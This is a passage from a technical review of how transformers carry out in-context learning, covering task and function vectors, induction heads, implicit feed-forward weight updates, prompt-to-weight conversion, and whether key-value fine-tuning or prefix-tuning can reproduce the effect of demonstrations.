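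Task vectors fit the idea of selection, since "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" doesn't include the colour of corn, which must come from the model's weights. But a vector could also describe a mapping newly learned from the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues describe the early layers as a learning algorithm that compresses the demonstrations into a vector, and the later layers as applying the resulting rule.

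### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this kind of information to particular attention heads. For each task, they averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct demonstrations. They then shuffled the labels in the prompts, which made the correct answer less likely, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct answer, and added up the average outputs of the top heads to form a function vector for the task. In GPT-J, they used 10 of the 448 heads.

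Todd and colleagues added the function vector to a hidden state about a third of the way through the layers, whereas Hendel and colleagues had replaced the hidden state. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation.

| Model and prompt | Without function vector | With function vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, zero-shot | 5.5% | 57.5% |
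| GPT-J, shuffled labels | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, zero-shot | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled labels | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly with ten intact demonstrations, so they measure how much of its in-context performance the vector recovers. Using only selected heads made a large difference. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole hidden state to GPT-J's zero-shot prompts, accuracy was only 9.5%.

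Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like the original prompts. When GPT-J completed sentences such as 'The word "x", means', adding the antonym vector raised the share of completions that gave an antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. The effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers, which suggests that it triggers further computation rather than simply pushing the output towards the answer. Adding the same vector to every word also could not produce antonyms, because if adding a vector v to "hot" gave "cold", adding v again would move further in the same direction instead of returning to "hot".

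The heads that form the function vector attend mostly to the demonstrations' labels, like the label-reading heads in the matching view. But they contribute to a description of the task rather than copying a label, and later layers apply that description to the question.

### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Inserting a vector shows that the vector is enough to trigger a task, but not that the model needs the attention heads that produce it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models need these heads by ablating them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B.

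They gave every head two scores. The induction score measures how closely the head's attention follows the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. The function-vector score measures how much the head's average output restores the correct answer when the labels are shuffled, as in Todd and colleagues' method. They used 26 of their 45 tasks to calculate function-vector scores and the other 19 to test the models, with ten demonstrations per prompt. They therefore did not choose and test heads on the same tasks.

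The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score were mostly different heads. The two groups did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads can therefore also remove some fairly strong function-vector heads.

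Yin and Steinhardt first removed between 1% and 20% of the heads without correcting for this problem, replacing the heads' outputs with averages. Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but function-vector heads had the larger effect, especially in larger models. They then repeated the test but kept the top 2% of heads of the other type intact. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

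This helps to explain why earlier studies gave induction heads a larger role. Olsson and colleagues got much of their causal evidence from small models, and they measured how much prediction improves through a text. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as models grew. Crosbie and Shutova did test few-shot tasks, but they removed the top induction heads without excluding those that might also be function-vector heads, so some of the damage they found may have come from losing the latter.

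The results do not rule out matching. The induction score measures only literal repetition, so it can miss heads that match by class, such as those Gao and Gao found in Qwen3-4B. The choice of tasks also matters, because models may well use task descriptions more when the answer is not in the prompt and copying more when it is. A model asked for the antonym of a new word or the capital of a new country cannot copy the answer from a demonstration, whereas in sentiment classification the right label is usually already in the prompt.

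Yin and Steinhardt also examined each Pythia model at eight points in training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, about when few-shot accuracy began to rise. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and kept getting stronger until the end of training, while accuracy continued to improve. Many of the final function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

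One explanation is that learning induction, which means finding and copying relevant tokens, helps a head later develop the more useful function of representing the task. Yin and Steinhardt favour this but call it a conjecture, since some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They also considered that function-vector heads might combine induction with another process. In that case, removing the heads with little induction should do less damage, but the damage was still substantial. A more direct test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

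### Replacing the demonstrations with an injected vector

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, tried to make practical use of such vectors. Their method, I2CL, runs the model on each demonstration separately and records the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts at the demonstration's last token in every layer. Averaging these over the demonstrations gives two vectors per layer. When the model processes a question, I2CL mixes them into the corresponding outputs at every token:

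new output = λ · (average from the demonstrations) + β · (output for the question's token).

Here λ and β are adjustable numbers, not the attention share used earlier. Each layer has one pair for attention and one for the feed-forward part, so Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, has 128 of these numbers. I2CL starts with λ at 0.1 and β at 1, then fits them by gradient descent in 100 passes over the same demonstrations.

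Llama 2 7B's accuracy across nine classification datasets averaged 58.1% zero-shot and 76.4% with demonstrations in the prompt. I2CL averaged 75.1%, compared with 66.2% for Hendel and colleagues' task vectors. Replacing I2CL's demonstration vectors with random noise lowered its accuracy to 34.6%. Results varied widely by dataset. I2CL beat ordinary demonstrations by 21 points on Subj, where demonstrations barely helped, but trailed them by 12 points on EmoC, a set of messages labelled by emotion.

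In I2CL, the question cannot attend to the demonstrations, so the model cannot match it against them. The order of the demonstrations cannot affect the vectors either, because the model processes each demonstration separately and the method averages the results. The model can therefore get most of the gain in accuracy without matching or order. But I2CL is not pure in-context learning, because gradient descent on the labels sets its 128 numbers. It also shows only that a model can use the demonstrations in this form, not that it normally does.

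### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a useful standard, which is that a model has formed a task vector if inserting the vector gives performance close to that of the demonstrations and better than zero-shot. Some tasks fail this test. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration made by blending the originals. In linear attention, one demonstration with input x and label y gives an implicit update of yxᵀ, a rank-one matrix whose outputs are all multiples of y. Several separate demonstrations add up to a matrix of higher rank, which can produce more varied outputs.

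A rank-one matrix W cannot perform most tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "B" into "b". Suppose Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y are then multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks W can perform are copying the input and reversing its sign.

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Task vectors scored 91% on turning lower case into upper case and 99% on the reverse. When the task combined both directions, they scored 55%, while ordinary demonstrations scored 100%. The model usually produced the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. Copying was an exception, as predicted, with task vectors scoring 98%. Antonyms were another, with 73% against 83% for ordinary demonstrations, which is consistent with the theory if opposites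 behave roughly like sign reversals.

The proof covers linear attention, so the results in Llama-7B support the idea but don't show that the model represents tasks in exactly this way. Using several vectors instead of one helped only a little. In the larger Llama-13B, Dong and colleagues kept four demonstrations in the prompt and inserted a vector at every arrow. Accuracy on two-way tasks was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for a single vector and 67.2% for the demonstrations alone.

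Counting causes similar problems. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested 14 simple tasks on Google's Gemma 3 models. On 12 of them, vectors from prompts with more demonstrations worked better, as expected if the vector sums up the evidence. The exceptions were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a short list. On these two tasks, vectors from 32-demonstration prompts recovered less than half of the in-context accuracy, although the models themselves improved with more demonstrations. The researchers suggest that counting requires keeping track of intermediate results, which a single vector at the end of the prompt may not capture.

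They also found that usable vectors appear only at certain tokens, mainly the colon just before an answer. A simple classifier could identify the task from hidden states throughout the prompt, but inserting most of those states into a zero-shot prompt did not make the model perform the task. For tasks with several parts, the models used representations spread over more tokens. The matching circuit that Gao and Gao found for classification was similarly spread over many heads.

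### How key-value fine-tuning could use the same route

On this view, the model first forms a representation of the task from the demonstrations, and later layers then apply it to the question. With key-value fine-tuning, the prompt contains no demonstrations, but the model could still form the same representation from the question's own tokens. For instance, training might change W_V so that a middle layer adds something close to the sentiment vector to the last token of any film review. The later layers would then receive much the same input as they do with demonstrations, so the two methods would share only the second stage.

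Fine-tuning could also drive the same later components without producing the same vector, or bypass them altogether.

Transplanting a vector could help to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could take the change that fine-tuning makes to the last token's hidden state at a middle layer, add it to the original model's hidden state on new questions, and see whether the model performs the task. They could then ablate the later components that respond to the demonstration vector and check whether in-context learning and fine-tuning both lose their gains. If the model performs the task in the first test and both gains disappear in the second, that would be good evidence of a shared second stage.

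A simpler, behavioural test is to fine-tune the model on film reviews with random labels. If fine-tuning mostly helps the model recognise a familiar task, this should still produce some of the gain, as demonstrations with random labels do. If it mostly teaches the model which label goes with which review, most of the gain should disappear. The idea that fine-tuning and demonstrations both work by helping the model recognise the task is most plausible for familiar tasks with meaningful labels, where recognition alone can account for some of the gain.

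## The view that context acts as a temporary change to feed-forward weights

The accounts so far place the effect of demonstrations in attention, or in a vector that attention builds. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe it as a change to a layer's feed-forward weights. They prove that, for a given token, a layer would produce the same output without the demonstrations if its feed-forward weights were changed in a particular way. The model never makes this change, so the update is implicit, like the one Dai and colleagues derived for attention. Unlike their derivation, this proof keeps the softmax, and it works for any prompt.

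### From a change in attention output to a change in weights

Take one token of the question, and leave out the residual connection for now, so that the feed-forward part receives only the attention output. Let a be the token's attention output without demonstrations, a_C its attention output with them, and δ = a_C − a the difference. The first feed-forward matrix, W₁, multiplies whichever vector it receives. To get the result for a_C from the input a, we need a change ΔW₁ such that

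(W₁ + ΔW₁) a = W₁ a_C, which means ΔW₁ a = W₁δ.

One solution is

ΔW₁ = (W₁δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the dot product of a with itself. Multiplying this matrix by a gives W₁δ · ‖a‖² / ‖a‖², which is W₁δ, as required. Everything after W₁ then receives the same input as it would with demonstrations, so the output is the same too. The formula works whenever a is not zero, and ΔW₁ has rank one because it is a single outer product.

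Suppose the attention output is a = (1, 1) without demonstrations and (3, 1) with them, so δ = (2, 0), and W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). W₁ maps (1, 1) to (2, 1) and (3, 1) to (4, 3). Since W₁δ = (2, 2) and ‖a‖² = 2, every entry of ΔW₁ = (W₁δ)aᵀ/‖a‖² is 1. W₁ + ΔW₁ therefore has the rows (2, 2) and (2, 1), and it maps (1, 1) to (4, 3), the same result that W₁ gives with demonstrations.

Other changes to W₁ also turn (1, 1) into (4, 3), such as adding 2 to both entries in its first column or to both entries on its diagonal. Dherin and colleagues choose the change with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This norm is 2 for the change in the example and about 2.8 for each alternative.

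Only one matrix satisfying ΔW₁a = W₁δ has the smallest norm. The equation fixes the dot product of each row of ΔW₁ with a. Any part of a row perpendicular to a makes the row longer without affecting that dot product, so the shortest row is a multiple of a, and the formula above gives these rows. This change also has no effect on inputs perpendicular to a, such as (1, −1) in the example. However, the matrix is unique only because the researchers chose the smallest norm as their criterion, and nothing in the model's computation requires the change to be the smallest. It is also unique only among changes that reproduce the vector W₁a_C. Other changes might reproduce just the layer's final output, since the nonlinear function after W₁ can give the same result for different inputs.

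The residual connection requires a second change. The new W₁ corrects what the feed-forward part computes, but the vector that bypasses it still lacks δ, which the demonstrations had added to the attention output. Dherin and colleagues therefore add δ to the bias, a vector that the feed-forward part adds to its output. They compare this update to task vectors and function vectors.

With both changes, the token leaves the first layer with the same hidden state it would have with demonstrations. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn, so every layer gets its own matrix change and its own vector.

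### The update as a series of gradient steps

Dherin and colleagues also follow the implicit weights as the context grows one token at a time. If the first context token moves the attention output in the example from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the second moves it on to (3, 1), each adds 0.5 to every entry of W₁. In general, if aᵢ is the attention output after i context tokens, the next token changes the implicit weights by

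W₁(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ) aᵀ / ‖a‖².

A context token that leaves the attention output alone contributes nothing.

This step can be written as gradient descent. Let Gᵢ = −W₁(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)aᵀ, and define the loss for this step as the sum of the products of matching entries in Gᵢ and the current weight matrix. The gradient of this loss is Gᵢ, so a step with learning rate 1/‖a‖² changes the weights by the amount above.

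Dherin and colleagues point out that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be described as gradient descent. Someone could add random numbers to W₁ at every step and work backwards to a loss for each addition. Dherin and colleagues' loss changes with every token, and its gradient does not depend on the current weights, which is also true of Ren and Liu's loss.

Dherin and colleagues are interested in the steps because each one measures how much one more token changes the attention output. They also show that, with linear attention and specially chosen weights, the steps add up to one ordinary gradient step on the squared error, much as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. For softmax attention, they rely on experiments.

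### Experiments on linear functions

The experiments use the linear regression task described earlier, with inputs of two numbers and usually 100 demonstrations. To check the identity, Dherin and colleagues trained a ten-layer transformer and computed the weight changes for every layer. They then compared the changed model, given no demonstrations, with the original model, given the demonstrations. The layers' outputs agreed to about one part in a million. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly shows that rounding errors do not build up through ten layers.

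They then compared the implicit updates with real fine-tuning. Starting from a trained one-layer transformer, they fine-tuned W₁ by stochastic gradient descent on the same examples, one at a time, with a tuned learning rate. The test loss fell in a similar way in both cases. The fall under the implicit updates is unsurprising, because training had already taught the model to predict better when given more demonstrations, and the implicit updates reproduce those predictions exactly.

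The implicit and fine-tuned changes to W₁ also pointed in similar directions. This result is more informative because the algebra does not guarantee it. A gradient step on an example changes W₁ by an outer product built from that example's own input, whereas the implicit update uses the attention output of the question. The result suggests that, in this model, demonstrations have an effect similar to training W₁. The experiment used a single layer trained only on regression and did not fine-tune the key and value projections.

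Another experiment replaced attention with a recurrent neural network, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and carries a summary forward. With attention, each successive token changed the implicit weights less, but with the recurrent network the changes stayed erratic. Dherin and colleagues offer this as a reason why such networks are worse at in-context learning. But the identity holds equally well for both designs, so the difference must come from how they combine the context, which the identity does not explain.

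### Extending the identity to language models

The main theorem applied to the last token, and its version with residual connections did not quite match the layers in common use. In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) extended the theorem to every position and layer, and included layer normalisation, which rescales vectors before the attention and feed-forward parts. Their formulas closely matched the outputs of a five-layer transformer on linear regression, but they did not test a language model.

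The identity in their theorem also holds under weak conditions. Without the context, the layer receives only the last token of the prompt, but a suitable weight change can make it produce the output that belongs to any other token, including one in the middle of a demonstration. Since a weight change can have the same effect as swapping one token for another, it is unsurprising that it can also have the same effect as adding demonstrations.

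*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* has since tested the idea on Google's Gemma 3 models and on Falcon-7B. Gemma's feed-forward part has no bias, but it has two input matrices and a trainable vector that scales its output. The researchers derived a rank-one change for each matrix and another change for the scaling vector. They then asked the smallest Gemma model they used, with 1 billion weights, for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars "from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot". For each new token, they calculated new weights to replace the request and all the text generated so far, then ran the model with both removed from its input.

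With 32-bit numbers, the changed model always produced the same token as the original. With the less precise 16-bit numbers that language models often use, 87.5% of tokens matched, and a more stable version of the update raised this to 100%. Falcon-7B's tokens matched at both levels of precision.

So the identity holds in real language models, to within rounding error. But to calculate the weights for each token, the researchers had to first run the model with the full context and record every layer's output, so the changed model reproduces a result that the original had already computed. Their five text prompts were instructions without demonstrations, including one for a haiku about three siblings. The identity applies to these prompts just as it applies to in-context learning.

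### One weight change for many tokens

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model one set of weights for every question, whereas the exact implicit update is specific to one token. Suppose a second token in the example has the attention output (1, −1) without demonstrations and (2, −1) with them. The first token's update has no effect on it, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1). A single matrix with 1.5 and 0.5 in each row works for both tokens. In two dimensions, these two tokens fully determine the matrix, so adding a third would usually leave no exact solution. A language model's vectors have many more dimensions, but a useful weight change would also have to work for far more tokens.

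Dherin and colleagues therefore looked for a compromise: the single matrix M that minimises the sum of ‖Maᵢ − W₁δᵢ‖² over a set of sample questions. They call this matrix a thought patch. They tested it in a one-layer transformer on linear regression, using between 1 and 100 sample questions. With few samples, the patch worked much better on those questions than on new ones, but the gap narrowed as they added more.

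In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. They ran the model on sample inputs with and without an instruction and recorded the difference in attention output at each layer. The best single vector for a layer is the average of these differences, which helps explain why averaged task vectors work. They found the best single matrix by least squares. The table gives the accuracy of the original model with the instruction and of the changed model without it.

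| Task | Original model with instruction | Changed model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |

For arithmetic, ten examples were enough to match the instruction. For the capitals, the fixed change lost much of the prompt's effect. On the invented pairs, accuracy dropped sharply when the question was worded differently from the samples, so the patch had partly adapted to the form of the prompt.

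A fixed weight change can also harm the model's performance on unrelated text. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) examines edits that write the effect of demonstrations into the feed-forward weights of a Qwen2 model. In 109 of the 138 runs the study classified, the edit included a gate that activates it only in a suitable context. A scripted edit without a gate nearly tripled the model's perplexity on ordinary text, while the gated version left it unchanged.

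### What an equivalent update explains

The exact identity shows that the effect of any context on one token, in one layer, can be written as a rank-one matrix and a vector. This is useful for designing edits and for measuring how much each part of a prompt matters, but it does not explain why demonstrations improve performance. Dherin and colleagues note that the identity holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained model. An untrained transformer given film reviews also has an implicit feed-forward update, but it cannot label the next review. The benefit of demonstrations must therefore come from the content of δ, which attention produces.

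The update also comes from comparing two runs of the model, one with the context and one without. Dherin and colleagues stress that the model does not compute δ in a single run, and that the learning process they describe never takes place in the hardware. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* likewise warns that a model need not be running a learning algorithm just because its context can be written as a weight change. Both papers therefore claim only that the weight change has the same effect as the context.

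### The same effect in different weights

The identity makes it hard to infer a mechanism from an equivalent weight update, and so to argue this way that demonstrations work like key-value fine-tuning. In linear attention, the change δ that the demonstrations make equals ΔW_ICL q, where q is the question token's query and ΔW_ICL is the update that Dai and colleagues assign to a matrix inside attention. Dherin and colleagues insert the same δ into their formula and get a change to W₁. One could also leave the matrices unchanged and add δ to the hidden state as a vector, or convert the prompt into added bias terms, as other researchers have done for linear attention. All these descriptions reproduce the same effect, so the match in output is not evidence for one over another.

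Researchers can also choose freely which layers to update. The Gemma researchers note that infinitely many updates give the same output, and that in theory changing the last layer alone could reproduce the effect of the whole context. In practice, changing only that layer caused numerical problems, but changing the last few worked well. They spread the update over all the layers to keep each change small. The update's location therefore reflects their preferences and is not evidence of where the model processes the context.

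The case is even clearer in GPT-J, where attention and the feed-forward part of each layer work in parallel on the same input, so the feed-forward part does not receive that layer's attention output. A change to the feed-forward weights can still provably reproduce everything that attention adds in the layer, even though the feed-forward part played no role in computing it.

The formula also gives a feed-forward update for key-value fine-tuning. Training W_K and W_V changes the first layer's attention output a for a question token. Substituting that change for δ gives a new W₁ and a bias that, with the original W_K and W_V, reproduce the fine-tuned layer's output for this token. But key-value fine-tuning leaves W₁ fixed, so the equivalent update does not identify the weights that training changed. Similarly, finding a change to W_K and W_V that reproduces the effect of demonstrations would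 not show that demonstrations work through those projections.

Locating the mechanism requires intervening in the model's computation. For example, researchers could run the model with demonstrations but give the feed-forward parts of certain layers the inputs they would receive without demonstrations, leaving attention as it is. If the gain from the demonstrations disappeared, those feed-forward parts would be passing it on. The same test on a model with fine-tuned key and value weights, using inputs from before fine-tuning, would show whether its gain depends on the same layers.

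## Can changed key and value projections do what demonstrations do?

For any one token, some change to the feed-forward weights reproduces the effect of demonstrations. Key-value fine-tuning is more constrained, because it can change only W_K and W_V and must use the same change for every question. If no such change could reproduce the effect of demonstrations, in-context learning and key-value fine-tuning would differ in what they can compute, whatever their mechanisms. The answer is clear for linear attention, but several features of real language models make it less certain for them.

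### The two updates side by side

In Dai and colleagues' algebra, demonstrations and fine-tuning each add an update to W_ZSL, the matrix that gives a linear attention head's zero-shot output. Let the columns of X be the hidden states of the question's tokens, and the columns of X′ those of the demonstration tokens. Written out in full, the updates are

ΔW_ICL = W_V X′X′ᵀ W_Kᵀ

ΔW_FT = ΔW_V XXᵀ W_Kᵀ + W_V XXᵀ ΔW_Kᵀ + ΔW_V XXᵀ ΔW_Kᵀ.

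The demonstrations' update, ΔW_ICL, doesn't contain X, the question's hidden states, so a given set of demonstrations contributes the same matrix whatever the question is. Every term of the fine-tuning update, ΔW_FT, contains XXᵀ, so changed key and value projections can only re-weight what the question's own tokens supply. Halving X would shrink ΔW_FT to a quarter of its size and leave ΔW_ICL unchanged.

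A case with single numbers shows the consequence. Suppose every hidden state is one number, W_Q, W_K and W_V all equal 1, the question is a single token x, and the demonstrations are two tokens, 1 and 2. The question token's query, key and value are all x, so it contributes x · x · x = x³ to the output. The demonstrations contribute 1 · 1 · x and 2 · 2 · x, which add up to 5x. The output with demonstrations is therefore

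x³ + 5x.

After key-value fine-tuning, the model's only input is the question. The question x has key W_K x and value W_V x, so the output is ax³, where a is the product of the new W_K and W_V. With the demonstrations, the output is 6 at x = 1 and 18 at x = 2. Matching the first output requires a = 6 and matching the second requires a = 2.25, so no single value of a works for both questions.

The mismatch also occurs with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. In any linear attention layer of this kind, multiplying the question's hidden states by c multiplies the zero-shot output by c³, both before and after key-value fine-tuning, because the query, key and value are each multiplied by c. The demonstrations' contribution is multiplied only by c, because the query changes but the demonstrations' keys and values do not. The fine-tuned model's zero-shot output can therefore match the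 original model's output with demonstrations for every c only if the demonstrations contribute nothing.

### Storing a prompt exactly

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, while looking for a way to make a prompt's effect permanent. They asked whether new key and value projections could produce the same key-value matrix from the question alone as the original projections produce from the prompt and question together. This matrix, which the query multiplies, is the sum of the outer products of keys and values. If every hidden state in the question is zero, the new projections give a zero matrix, but the original matrix still includes the prompt's contribution, which is generally not zero. Changing the existing key and value weights therefore cannot reproduce the prompt's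 effect for every possible input.

This step concerns the key-value matrix, not the layer's output. When the question is all zeros, its query is also zero, so the output is zero with or without the prompt. In the one-number case, the key-value matrices at x = 0 are 5 and 0, but both outputs are 0. The comparison at x = 1 and x = 2 shows that the outputs differ too.

Chen and colleagues solved the problem by adding a trainable bias to the key-value matrix itself. The required bias is ΔW_ICL, which is 5 in the example, and x · (x² + 5) gives the right output for every x. The constants that many models already add to each key and each value would not work here. With key kx + b and value vx + c, the output is (kx + b)(vx + c)x. For this to equal x³ + 5x, kv must be 1, kc + vb must be 0 and bc must be 5. By the first condition, k and v have the same sign, so by the second, b and c have opposite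 signs, which contradicts the third.

Converting a prompt in a model with many layers involves running it through the model once and storing its contribution to the key-value matrix at each linear attention layer as a bias. If attention has a normaliser, a second bias stores the prompt's contribution to it. The conversion is exact when three conditions hold. The mask must stop the prompt's tokens from attending to the question, or their keys and values would change with each question. The normaliser must split into separate contributions from the prompt and the question. Positions should also be relative, since removing the prompt would otherwise shift the question's positions and require a correction.

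They first checked the conversion on linear attention models of several sizes. The converted models' logits, the scores that determine the next-token probabilities, differed from the original models' logits with the prompt by between 0.3 and 4.3 parts per million, which is rounding error. They then used a task on sequences of letters, in which a random letter follows the first "a" and the same letter must follow every later "a". A 12-layer model scored 99.95% with the relevant context and 2.23% without it. After conversion, it scored 99.95% without the context.

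GPT-2 uses softmax attention, so Chen and colleagues had to approximate the prompt's contribution with a kernel. Removing the prompt changed GPT-2's logits by 16.56%. Adding the biases reduced this error to 9.17%, recovering a little under half of the prompt's effect. The biases still carried over some of the prompt's content. With "Bill Gates was born at Seattle, Washington" converted into biases, the model continued "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft". Without the prompt or the biases, it named a cryptocurrency exchange.

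These experiments show what an added bias can do, but they don't test whether training W_K and W_V can come close to the same result. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier paper as showing that fine-tuning alone is not enough to capture context. That claim is broader than the proof, which covers only changes to two matrices in one linear attention layer and requires equality on every possible input.

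### What real models allow

Real language models use softmax, rescale their hidden states, often begin every prompt with the same token, and get only certain kinds of input. The consequences below are inferences from the attention formulas and still need testing in a language model.

With softmax, fine-tuning comes closer to matching the effect of demonstrations in the one-number case, but still cannot match it exactly. Without demonstrations, the question token gets all the attention weight, so the fine-tuned output is W_V x and W_K has no effect. With the demonstrations, the output is about 1.58 at x = 1 and 1.94 at x = 2, so matching it would require a W_V of 1.58 at x = 1 and 0.97 at x = 2. At x = 0, all three tokens get equal weight and the output with demonstrations is 1, the average of 0, 1 and 2, whereas the fine-tuned output is 0 for any W_V.

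Layer normalisation rules out that last case because it rescales hidden states to a roughly standard size before attention. If x can only be 1 or −1, linear attention with a = 6 reproduces the demonstrations exactly. Chen and colleagues considered restrictions of this general kind in an appendix and concluded that conversion might be possible under very specific circumstances, but that these probably do not arise in practice.

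One obstacle is that the change needed to match the demonstrations depends on the length of the question. If the question has n tokens, each equal to 1 or −1, the output is (n + 5)x with demonstrations and anx with fine-tuning, where x is the last token. The two are equal when a = 1 + 5/n, which is 6 for one token, 3.5 for two and 1.5 for ten. A fine-tuned layer could therefore match the demonstrations on questions of one length but would overshoot or undershoot on the rest. Length also matters with softmax, because a longer question usually leaves a smaller share of the attention weight for the demonstrations.

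Many models begin every input with the same start token, which gives key-value fine-tuning a way around the main objection. The attention mask prevents this token from attending to later ones, so its hidden state in every layer is the same for all questions. Its key and value are therefore also the same for all questions, and training W_K and W_V can change them.

In an extended version of the example, each hidden state has two numbers. The question is (x, 0), the demonstrations are (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the start token is (0, 1). At first W_Q, W_K and W_V all select only the first number, so the start token contributes nothing and the output with demonstrations is again x³ + 5x. If training changes W_K to (1, 1) and W_V to (1, 5), the question's key and value are still x, but the start token's key becomes 1 and its value 5. The start token then adds 1 · 5 · x = 5x, so the fine-tuned layer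 without demonstrations gives the same output as the original layer with them, for every x.

Chen and colleagues noted that extra start tokens inside the attention layers would have the same effect as their bias but require more computation. A token already in the prompt could also have this effect. So could the fixed words that open a template, such as "Sentence:", because nothing before them varies.

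One start token can't always replace several demonstrations, because it adds a matrix of rank one to each head, whereas several demonstrations can add one of higher rank. In the example, one number in the hidden state is used only for the start token, so retraining can change that token's key and value without changing the question's. In a real model, the start token's hidden state probably overlaps with those of other tokens, so a change meant for it would affect them too.

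If training does use the start token, the two methods would be more alike in mechanism as well as in output. A head could learn a start-token key that matches queries from good reviews and a value that promotes "positive", which would work much like a stored demonstration. To test this, researchers could check whether attention to the first token depends more on the review's sentiment after key-value fine-tuning, and whether restoring that token's original keys and values removes the gain.

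Even without a start token, an approximation may be good enough if the questions are similar. In the original one-number case, a = 2.25 is exact at x = 2 and within 6% between 1.9 and 2.1, but at x = 1 the output is 62.5% too low. Larger hidden states also let W_V fit more questions exactly. If W_K stays fixed, a head's first-layer output is W_V times a weighted average of the question's hidden states. For any set of questions whose averages are linearly independent, some W_V gives exactly the required outputs. In GPT-3, up to 12,288 such averages could be independent, one for each number in a hidden state. But a W_V that fits those questions may not work on new ones.

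The algebra therefore rules out an exact match on all inputs in a bare linear attention layer, but not a close match on film reviews in a language model. It also doesn't show whether gradient descent on a few labelled reviews would find such a match.

### Training keys and values instead of projections

Some methods use gradient descent but keep the form of a prompt. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021) places trainable vectors before the input in every layer, where they supply extra keys and values, and leaves the model's weights fixed. In linear attention, a trained prefix, like demonstrations, adds a matrix that does not depend on the question. A prefix made of the demonstrations' own keys and values would reproduce their effect exactly, with or without softmax, if the question's tokens kept the positions they had after the demonstrations.

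The length of a prefix limits how it can change a head's output. He et al. point out that the change can be full-rank only if the prefix has at least as many vectors as the head's values have dimensions. In the *Prefix-Tuning* experiments, though, performance rose only up to a length of about 200 for summarising text and only 10 for describing the contents of tables, then fell slightly. With little training data, prefixes that started from the activations of real words did much better than those that started from random numbers.

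Petrov and colleagues showed that the ratio between the question tokens' attention weights stays fixed in a single layer. This applies to prefixes as well as demonstrations. A prefix of one vector also always pushes the layer's output towards the same point.

Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the effect of the fixed ratio with a one-layer, one-head transformer they had trained to sort ten digits into ascending order. It sorted them correctly 91% of the time and had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. When they fine-tuned all its weights to sort in descending order, accuracy on that task reached 85% and the attention pattern reversed. With a one-vector prefix, accuracy stayed at 0%, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first.

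Prefixes worked well when the model already had the required skill. Petrov and colleagues trained another one-layer model on four tasks, sorting digits in ascending or descending order and adding 1 or 2 to each digit, without indicating which task to perform. The model scored around 25% on each. A one-vector prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. With a longer prefix, a deeper model also performed a new combination of tasks, sorting in ascending order and then adding 1, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it appears.

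That failure was not due to a shortage of trainable parameters. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding a trainable low-rank matrix to each chosen weight matrix, reached 92% on the counting task in a four-layer model, while a prefix with the same number of trainable parameters scored 0%. However, Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA to the feed-forward weights, and in the sorting test they trained all the weights. The two results therefore show that changing weights can do more than adding a prefix, but not that changing W_K and W_V alone would have been enough.

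The limits are also looser in deep models, where a prefix in one layer changes the queries and keys of later layers. Petrov and colleagues analysed this effect in two attention layers with nothing in between. The prefix adds terms to the second layer's scores, each depending on the content of at most one of the two tokens being compared. It can only make the term that depends on both tokens smaller or larger, whereas a new W_K can change how the two tokens interact.

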